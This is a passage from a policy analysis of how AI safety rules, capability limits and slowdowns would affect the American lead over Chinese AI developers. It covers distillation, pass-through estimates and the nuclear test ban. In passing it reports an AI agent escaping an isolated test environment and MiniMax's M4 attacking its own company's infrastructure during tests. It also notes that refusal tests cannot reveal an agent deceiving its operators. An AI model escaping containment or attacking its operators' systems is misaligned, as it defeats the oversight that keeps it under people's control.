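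A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

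The effect on the lead depends heavily on how a limit ends. Suppose the American lead is six months, nothing carries over to China, and American developers reach the limit and wait four months.

- If the limit then lifts for everyone, Chinese developers never have to wait. The lead falls to two months. A wait of six months or more would eliminate it.
- If each developer has to qualify separately, and Chinese developers also need four months, the lead stays at six.
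- If American developers publish the methods they used to qualify, and Chinese developers then need only one month, the lead falls to three.

The second case might even understate the rule's burden on Chinese developers. Chan cites investigations by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and others that found Chinese models lag behind American ones in basic safety features such as resistance to jailbreaks. Developers with weaker safeguards could take longer to qualify, which would lengthen the American lead.

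Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity, doesn't reflect what a model learns afterward from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. A developer at the limit could keep improving its model that way, so the limit would probably burden the leader less than calculated above.

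A high ceiling might also matter less to China than to the United States. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are not trying to build artificial general intelligence and care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and government. A ceiling well above what those uses need would do little to hinder that strategy. But some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have larger ambitions.

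OpenAI wants shared limits partly so that cautious labs don't fall behind. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from an isolated test environment, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". If China doesn't take part, OpenAI's proposal could put the whole American industry at a similar disadvantage.

### Limits on open-weight release

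A ban on releasing the weights of powerful models would disrupt Chinese developers' plans much more than those of the leading American companies, which already keep their best models closed. Chinese developers have gained users around the world by releasing their models openly. According to Just Security, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Developers have built more than 200,000 other models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

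Open release also saves chips, because users run the models on their own hardware. If a ban on open release made a Chinese developer move a tenth of its training compute to serving those users, and its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, its next model would arrive about 1.4 months later. Revenue from those users could eventually pay for more chips. The developer would lose more in influence and adoption, which don't count toward the lead.

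China might accept some limits, because it is introducing some of its own. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax then completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The controls would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through a website, an app or a programming interface. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, concluded that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the outflow but was not doing so. The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may adopt "tiered governance" of open-weight models to manage their security risks.

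Chinese companies have also begun to withhold some weights. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its new M4 model and offers them separately to approved Chinese research institutions. In MiniMax's tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure. The more Chinese developers restrict releases on their own, the less an international limit would add to their burden.

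### Inspection and enforcement

Inspectors who visit a company's data centers or read its training records may learn how it builds its models. American developers have more to lose from this. Chan notes that they have pulled back from sharing their best research, while many Chinese labs publish detailed technical reports along with their weights. If a leaked training method saved Chinese developers two months, a six-month American lead would shrink to four, even if the inspections delayed no one. Inspections in China could reveal how many advanced chips its developers have and whether they smuggled any. Revealing this wouldn't speed up American research much, but it could lead to tighter export controls.

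A rule may also be enforced more strictly in one country than in the other. In the United States, employees can talk to journalists, states can sue, and judges can order a company to hand over its records. China has no independent courts or free press to expose a violation that its government wants to ignore. If a rule requires a three-month delay, and American developers wait the full three months while Chinese developers wait only half that time, a six-month American lead falls to 4.5 months.

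A country with weak courts can still enforce its rules strictly. Chinese regulators can withdraw a product without first winning a lawsuit, while an American company can challenge an order and perhaps get it suspended. If the Chinese government wanted a rule to work, it could probably enforce it quickly. It would be harder for the United States to verify that China had done so.

### The nuclear test ban

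The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, is a good example of a rule that is the same for every country but affects them unequally. It bans all nuclear explosions by every member, but the Arms Control Association's counts show that the countries that negotiated it had conducted very different numbers of nuclear tests.

| Country | Tests before the treaty opened | Year of last test before the treaty |
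|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1996 |
| India | 1 | 1974 |

A country that stops testing nuclear weapons has to maintain them by inspecting them, replacing parts and simulating how they would behave. Past tests were valuable because scientists could check the simulations against them. The United States had the most test data and planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on maintaining its weapons this way, including on supercomputers and giant lasers. China had done less than a twentieth as many tests and had weaker computers.

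Supporters in the Clinton administration argued that the test ban would therefore preserve an American advantage. Opponents thought it would hurt the United States more than its rivals. Six former defense secretaries wrote to Senate leaders in 1999 that confidence in American weapons would erode without tests. Other critics expected rivals to carry out small secret tests while the United States obeyed the ban. The Senate rejected the treaty that October by 51 votes to 48.

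China negotiated as though it expected the ban to be a heavy burden. It kept testing during the negotiations and carried out its last announced test on July 29, 1996, the day before its own moratorium began. It sought an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, from which it could also have learned about weapons, and dropped the demand only in June 1996. It also worried that inspections would be intrusive. The final text requires 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council to approve an inspection, a compromise between the American and Chinese positions. In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston treats China's signing as a case of accepting limits on its relative power, largely out of concern for its international image.

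India refused to sign, objecting that the established nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons in laboratories. It carried out more tests in 1998.

Later evidence suggests that the treaty's American opponents overestimated how hard it would be to maintain weapons without testing. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the United States could do so for its existing weapons if it spent enough on the work. The worry about unequal compliance was harder to dismiss. In 2020 the State Department said that activity and secrecy at Lop Nur, China's test site, raised concerns about whether China was keeping to a zero-yield standard, which bans any nuclear explosion, however small. Both countries had signed the treaty in 1996, but neither had ratified it.

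The test ban stopped each country's testing at whatever stage it had reached, so the country with the most accumulated knowledge stayed ahead. A capability ceiling sets the same level for everyone, which lets the follower catch up. An AI agreement that stopped all new training runs on the same day would resemble the test ban and might preserve the American lead, while OpenAI's proposed limits would put more of the early burden on the leader. The comparison with the test ban becomes less accurate over time, because copying a model is far easier than copying a bomb and AI developers can keep improving existing models without large training runs.

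### The rules Chinese developers already follow

A new rule can change the lead only through the work it adds to what developers already do, and Chinese developers already follow many rules. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write narrow rules for particular technologies on top of general laws on cybersecurity and data. In 2026 the narrow rules included some on AI agents and on companion services that imitate people.

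China's central rule for chatbots is a set of interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company that offers a public service capable of influencing opinion or mobilizing people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the regulator. An app that only connects to a filed model goes through a simpler local registration. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps already on the market must display the name and filing number of the model they use.

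To assess a model under a 2024 standard on basic security, developers should have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, the first group of which concerns violations of "core socialist values". In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers should be acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. A newer national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

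These tests take very little computing, since a model can answer a few thousand questions in minutes. Most of the burden is in cleaning training data, preparing questions and waiting for approval. Baidu, China's largest search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until the end of August, after getting approval. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that a company in Hangzhou failed its first assessment without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

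Those are early cases, and Baidu's wait began before the government had finished writing the rules. The system now handles many more services. It completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, or about two a day, although the notice doesn't give waiting times or the number of rejections. Even a long wait wouldn't necessarily change the lead, because the interim measures exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. While a Chinese lab waits for approval to offer a model to the public, it can use that model to help build the next one.

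Content controls also seem to reduce a model's reasoning ability very little. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, such as those about Taiwan. Perplexity reported that the new version did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning tests. If censorship had weakened the model's reasoning, retraining might have improved its scores, though the censorship could also have done damage that retraining didn't reverse.

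Regulators actively enforce the content rules, and reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. The courts are more lenient about compensation. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which providers are liable for harm from generative AI software only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as systems become more autonomous.

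### Content control and protection against catastrophe

A model can pass a test of political content and still help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Chan mentions poor jailbreak resistance in models from a country with strict content rules, which is a sign of this gap. The two kinds of safety do overlap, since a company with test questions, filters and a compliance team could add questions about biological weapons at little extra cost. But refusal tests can't show whether an AI agent would deceive its operators or escape their control.

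Chinese authorities have paid more attention to these dangers since 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely and had launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025. That September, TC260, a national standards committee, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In another analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised keeping sensitive material on those subjects out of training data. TC260 published version 3.0 in September 2026.

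The frameworks are guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a toolbox without the force of law that laid the groundwork for later rules. The newsletter AI Safety in China found that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding obligations for AI developers. TC260's 2025 emergency response guidelines did not explicitly address frontier risks, although the reporting channels they set up could be useful in a catastrophe. Standards for AI agents may go further. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a plan that deals mainly with data leaks and similar failures but also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

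Chinese companies have taken some of the more direct steps voluntarily, such as Moonshot's removal of hacking material. According to Ma, DeepSeek has published a policy for managing systemic risks, with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. These promises resemble the American companies' frameworks, but SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework enforceable, and China has no equivalent duty. A shared rule based on SB 53 would therefore add a larger burden for Chinese developers than for American ones, who already follow SB 53. In practice, the extra burden would depend on how strictly China enforced the rule.

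### Checking a proposed rule

A single rule can combine several of these effects. Suppose a rule requires $25 million of testing, adds a 20% compute overhead and halts all capability research for two months. The American developer's training run costs $25 billion, and its compute grows fourfold a year. The Chinese developer's run costs $500 million, and its compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Part of the rule | Delay to the American developer | Delay to the Chinese developer |
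|---|---|---|
| Testing | less than 0.1 months | 0.6 months |
| Compute overhead | 1.6 months | 2.4 months |
| Research halt | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |
| Total | 3.6 months | 5.0 months |

If both developers comply fully and no delay carries over between them, a six-month American lead grows to 7.4 months. If the Chinese developer completes only half of its required delay, the lead falls to 4.9 months. The rule leaves the lead unchanged if the Chinese developer completes a little over 70% of its delay. In this example, which side gains depends on compliance, and the differences in budget and chips determine only how much cheating it takes to reverse the result.

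The following checks can identify the main inequalities in a real proposal:

1. List the leading developers in each country and see which of them the rule covers. A threshold based on revenue or compute may miss a close follower.
2. Find out what each developer already does under its own country's laws or its own policies, and count only the additional work.
3. Convert fixed costs and compute overheads into months separately for each country, using that country's budgets and growth in compute.
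4. If the rule limits capability, work out who will reach the limit first, and whether it lifts for everyone at once or each developer has to qualify.
5. Check whether the rule restricts something that one side depends on, such as open-weight release. Record losses of revenue or adoption separately from the delay in months.
6. Ask what inspectors would see, and how many months a rival could save by learning it.
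7. Estimate how much of the required delay each side would actually serve, and whether the other side could detect cheating.
8. Put the delays into the lead formula, then vary the least certain numbers to see which of them would change the direction of the result.

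## Estimating how much of an American slowdown would also slow China

If a slowdown binds only American developers, the result of the lead formula depends mostly on the length of the delay, the current lead, and the pass-through (the share of the American delay that carries over to China). Several groups have measured the lead. The pass-through is harder to estimate because American developers have never slowed down together for long enough to show how Chinese developers would respond.

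### Current estimates of the lead

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

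Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI compares models on its own index of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* also covers hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The writer Dan Wang gives an overall judgment in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, as does Amodei in the essay that announced Anthropic's delays.

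| Source | What it compares | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | general ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Wang | leading American and Chinese labs overall | 6 to 9 months |
| Amodei | American and Chinese models overall | rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

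The choice of index explains much of the disagreement. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, came 52 days after Fable 5.1. But StanislavKrym pointed out in a discussion on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) that on Epoch's index an American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had already passed Kimi's score on April 23, six months before Kimi's release.

One likely reason is that developers can prepare for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. If Chinese models do better on tests their developers have seen, estimates based on public tests will understate the American lead.

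The date of measurement also matters. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It has grown by a day every day since, and will continue to until someone releases a better open-weight model.

All the measured figures also leave out unreleased models. A commenter in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at under two months, because Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Someone replied that Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. Counting Mythos would make the gap about six months.

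China also has unreleased models, including two known examples, the versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax's M4 with full hacking ability. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have limited visibility into what the country's unreleased models can do. American companies probably still hold back more, since most Chinese developers depend on open releases to win users. Six months is a reasonable central estimate of the American lead, and three to twelve months is plausible.

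### Why today's lead doesn't show what a slowdown would do

Two extreme cases could both leave China six months behind the United States. In the first, Chinese developers only copy, matching each American model six months after it appears. In the second, they learn nothing from American models and follow the same path six months later. Benchmark scores would look identical in both cases, but if American developers stopped for three months, their lead would stay at six months in the first case and shrink to three in the second.

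This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into homegrown and US-derived parts. The pass-through depends on the share of China's *current progress* that comes from new American work. If Chinese developers would advance at 70% of their present speed without new American work to learn from, the pass-through is 0.3. Knowledge they have already absorbed doesn't count, because an American pause can't take it away.

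Scores could be misleading even during a pause. If Chinese developers rely on copying American models and are six months behind, they would keep improving after the Americans stopped because they would still have six months of American work to copy. After three months they would be only three months' worth of progress behind, and commentators would probably report that China was catching up. After the Americans resumed, the Chinese developers would run out of models to copy, and the gap would return to six months.

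*America First*, a Substack post from the summer of 2026, asks whether China relies enough on copying American models that slowing American companies alone would slow AI worldwide, without a treaty. The post calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models".

### Distillation

tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention, because it plausibly has a large effect on Chinese models and is relatively fixable.

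The most detailed public evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use, with companies selling software to automate it and specialist workers preparing the training material. Three of its examples show how distillation works:

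- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scoring and refining it before training smaller Qwen models.
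- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model to organize such work.

These examples suggest that an American slowdown would slow China less than the word "industrial" implies. The last team used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, nearly two years before the team's paper came out, so an American pause in 2026 would not have delayed that project. Most of the student models are also small, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Beijing encourages distillation mainly to put cheap AI into factories. Much of what Reuters found therefore helps China adopt AI more than it helps its best developers catch up. However, a company that distills the newest American models to build a flagship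 model has good reasons not to publish a paper about it.

American officials believe Chinese companies are distilling American models, or training on their outputs, on a large scale. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side estimated how much distillation contributed.

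Anthropic is one of the companies that link Chinese progress to American technology. In an essay about where the two countries might stand in 2028, it argues that America's task is largely to avoid squandering its advantage, by deciding "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". The company has records of how customers use its models, so it can see suspicious activity that outsiders can't. But it also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because restrictions on Chinese developers would protect its sales as well as the American lead. It forbids customers to train competing systems on its models' output without permission, and Chinese companies undercut its prices. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), a Chinese article about a visit by American AI specialists to 14 Chinese labs, puts the cost of running DeepSeek V4-Pro at 1/11 to 1/28 that of a comparable Anthropic model.

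### Other ways Chinese developers use American work

As explained earlier, smuggled chips add nothing to the pass-through, even if they account for much of Chinese models' quality. The reinforcement learning practice tasks that tilmanr and Schaeffer say Chinese developers buy also add nothing, unless the companies that make the tasks slow down along with their American customers.

Published methods matter more, but the evidence is thin. *If the US slows down AI research won’t China just get there*, an undated FAQ, argues that a US slowdown might slow China because Chinese work relies significantly on research published abroad. That was probably truer when American labs published more. The effect also depends on what slows down, since a halt to all capability research would eventually leave less to publish, but a six-week delay to one training run wouldn't stop researchers from publishing.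 *America First* notes that American labs now also use several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered. An American company that slows down can keep reading Chinese papers, which would help it recover some of the lost time.

Researchers who return to China bring what they learned in American labs, so each would bring less if those labs had discovered less. But a slowdown could also lead more of them to return. Wang says that Chinese researchers come to the United States for higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to much more compute. A rule that sharply cut the compute available for capability research would remove one of those attractions. Either of these opposing effects could be larger.

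Theft could matter more than any of these. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying algorithmic secrets. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that a security start-up broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts, and argues that a government's hackers could do far more. A successful theft would make China's progress depend heavily on American progress, so the pass-through would be high, but the theft would already have destroyed most of the lead. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security could therefore protect more of the lead than it gave up.

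Finally, Chinese engineers can use American models as research assistants. During an American pause, they wouldn't get better American models, but they would keep the existing ones, and Chinese models a few months behind are decent substitutes. For now, this probably adds little to how much an American slowdown would also slow China.

### Evidence of independent innovation

Chinese developers have had much less compute than American ones. Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone had spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the well-known Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The visitors described by Huxiu estimated that China had about an eighth of America's compute and was two to three years behind on that measure. Standard scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it, implied that Chinese models should be more than two years behind.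 The visitors put the actual gap at six to eight months, and calculated that Chinese labs were getting four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as the scaling laws predicted.

Chinese labs certainly developed some of this efficiency themselves. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which cuts by 93% the memory a model needs to keep track of the text it is processing. The technique spread through the Chinese industry within a year. Developers can't get this kind of invention by distillation, because a model's answers don't show how to build a better one. Several labs also told the visitors that they adopt a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%, which suggests that they have plenty of large improvements to choose from.

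But the figure of four to seven times includes more than innovation. It is the progress left after subtracting what scaling laws can explain, so it also includes anything else that raises capability without adding to the official chip count. Examples include smuggled chips that nobody counted and distillation, where the American developer's compute produced the answers used for training.

Amazon can buy advanced chips freely, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the best closed models on December 3. That was about three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so chips alone don't decide who keeps up. Moonshot may have better researchers, may have distilled more, or may have spent more on its model, but the scores don't show which of these explains the gap.

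### A range for the pass-through

If Huxiu is right that compute alone would have left Chinese models 24 to 36 months behind, and that they were actually about seven months behind, then something other than counted compute gave China an extra 17 to 29 months of progress. If this happened over the roughly 42 months between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Huxiu's article in May 2026, the extra progress was roughly 40% to 69% of those 42 months.

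The pass-through depends on how much of that extra progress came from American work.

| Share of the extra progress that came from American work | Implied pass-through |
|---|---|
| one quarter | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| one half | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| three quarters | 0.30 to 0.52 |

The top row fits the view of the two people who told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, while the bottom row fits the American official's view that it was the main one. A defensible range is therefore 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.3 is a sensible single value.

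Astral Codex Ten's account of China's "fast follow" strategy can serve as a check. In that account, smuggled chips and stolen technology would keep the gap at one to two years over the next decade, instead of four to five. Dividing the three-year difference by ten years gives 0.3. The pass-through would be somewhat lower, because part of the benefit comes from chips, which an American slowdown wouldn't affect. The account describes the strategy loosely, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

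All these figures are averages over several years, and the pass-through for a particular requirement could be quite different. The figures also leave out any slowdown that Chinese developers would choose themselves, as rivals do in Gan's model.

If American developers stopped completely, China would catch up after a number of months equal to the lead divided by (1 − pass-through).

| American lead | Pass-through of 0.1 | Pass-through of 0.3 | Pass-through of 0.5 |
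|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6.7 months | 8.6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 13.3 months | 17.1 months | 24 months |

The uncertainty about the lead matters more than the uncertainty about the pass-through. Going from the shortest plausible lead to the longest quadruples the time, while going from the lowest pass-through to the highest doesn't quite double it. Every figure in the table supports Abu Baker's argument that the United States could stop for a month without losing its lead, but none comes close to the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires. Lifland concludes that making the risk very small would probably take an international agreement.

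### What would raise or lower it

American companies could make distillation harder by detecting and banning accounts that harvest their models' answers, or by releasing their best models to fewer customers. This would lower the pass-through, so an American pause would slow China less, but it would also slow China before the pause began.

Blocking distillation lowers the pass-through but makes a later pause safer. Suppose the lead is six months and the pass-through is 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from distillation. If American companies blocked all distillation, the pass-through would fall to 0.1 and Chinese developers would advance at 80% of their former speed, so after a year they would be 8.4 months behind. If American developers then paused for three months, China would advance by 2.1 months' worth of progress, because it would keep only the 70% of its former speed that is homegrown. It would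 advance by the same amount during a pause if distillation had never been blocked. The pause would shrink the gap from 8.4 months to 6.3 with blocking, and from 6 to 3.9 without it.

In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since some distillation would continue and Chinese developers would look for substitutes. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, but attributes this to export controls and the state of Chinese chips, not only to a crackdown on distillation.

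The pass-through should fall as a pause goes on, partly because there is less left to copy. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Chinese developers who expected no new American models for a year would also have a strong reason to end that dependence by hiring more researchers and producing their own training data. For a pause of a year or more, it is safer to assume a value near the bottom of the range.

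**AI that speeds up AI research.** In September 2026, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain said in an interview that the labs' published evidence didn't strongly suggest that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent (Lambert 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). tilmanr and Schaeffer point to newer evidence that it may come sooner, including METR's November assessment of how fast research at Anthropic was accelerating.

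If research does accelerate, American companies will have more reason to keep their best models for their own researchers. Chinese developers would then have less to distill, and their own models would do more of their research, so more of their progress would be homegrown. Both changes would lower the pass-through. Theft would raise it, because a stolen model that can do research would keep producing advances for the thief.

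With acceleration, each month of a complete stop would also erode more of the American lead, since China could achieve more in that time. A partial slowdown might erode less of it. Parrack argues that the American advantage in compute would let US developers match China's research speed with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety and security. They would then keep their lead while working well below their maximum speed, however much their slowdown also slowed China.

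## Testing the argument that regulation lets China win

Many opponents of AI regulation in the United States argue that it would hand the lead to China. The strongest version of the argument has four premises:

1. Safety rules slow American AI.
2. They don't slow Chinese AI as much.
3. The lost months could change which country leads.
4. Losing those months would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

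All four have to hold for the same rule. A year-long halt and a duty to publish a safety plan are both "regulation", but a successful argument against one may not apply to the other.

### From a 2023 essay to the White House

The argument that regulation lets China win is older than ChatGPT. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

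The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 essay, where he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance in it. He predicted that China would spread its AI through 5G networks, foreign loans and apps like TikTok, according to the passages copied on buchman.co.il's *Why AI will save the world*. He proposed letting companies of every size build AI aggressively without government interference, and putting no barriers in the way of open-source AI, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*. Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* that mentioning China changed Andreessen's conversations with policymakers.

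In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before AI models were released. The site carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. When President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

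Later in 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the head of a technology trade group, who called this moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements that warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, but California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois have gone ahead with theirs, according to *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026). The moratorium would have covered laws as different as disclosure duties for developers and Colorado's rules for users, so a single slogan about China couldn't be true of all of them.

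By June 2026 Sacks had left the White House. In *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Moriarty (2026) reported Sacks's warning that the United States could lose a lead of six to nine months through overregulation. In July Representative Brian Babin (2026), a Texas Republican, made a similar case in *Trump sees the China threat*.

The dispute escalated in September. On the 10th, Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and was worried about failing to "win AI". He put the American lead at about a year, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). Shortly afterward, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on slowing down. He asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies and an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety.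 Altman and Elon Musk supported the call for a slowdown, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Trump replied that "whoever wins with AI wins". The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centers (Chitwood 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). Sacks objected that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). One company can slow down without permission, but competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei wanted a waiver.

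In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens America's chances of doing either. China already leads in open-weight models, and Leavy thinks the plan's inspections, tests and power to withdraw a model would cripple American open-weight models.

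Amodei shares much of his critics' fear. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, he believes that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He and Leavy disagree mainly about whether democracies should use up a lead for the sake of safety or keep it.

### What each side stands to gain

Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, which would bear some of the cost of regulation. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the race with China and opposes a patchwork of state laws. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Transformer also lists Sacks's investments in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

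Supporters of regulation have interests too. Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. One possible reason is that large developers can afford inspections that would burden smaller competitors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay more for a company whose product sounds powerful enough to be dangerous. Some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's policy received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder.

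OpenAI has been on both sides of this argument. Its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of everything from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules. In 2026 Altman backed a slowdown, and Brockman later helped write OpenAI's proposal for shared limits. This reversal is a reason to judge the argument by its premises, since a company's support for it can depend on whether it is convenient at the time.

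### How much the rules slow each country

Nearly every safety rule slows American developers a little, so the length of the delay matters more than whether there is one. Alexander estimates that disclosure and testing laws delay developers by less than a week, although Krishnan suspects the true figure is much higher. A 60-to-90-day wait before new models are allowed to assist AI research could set every American developer back several months.

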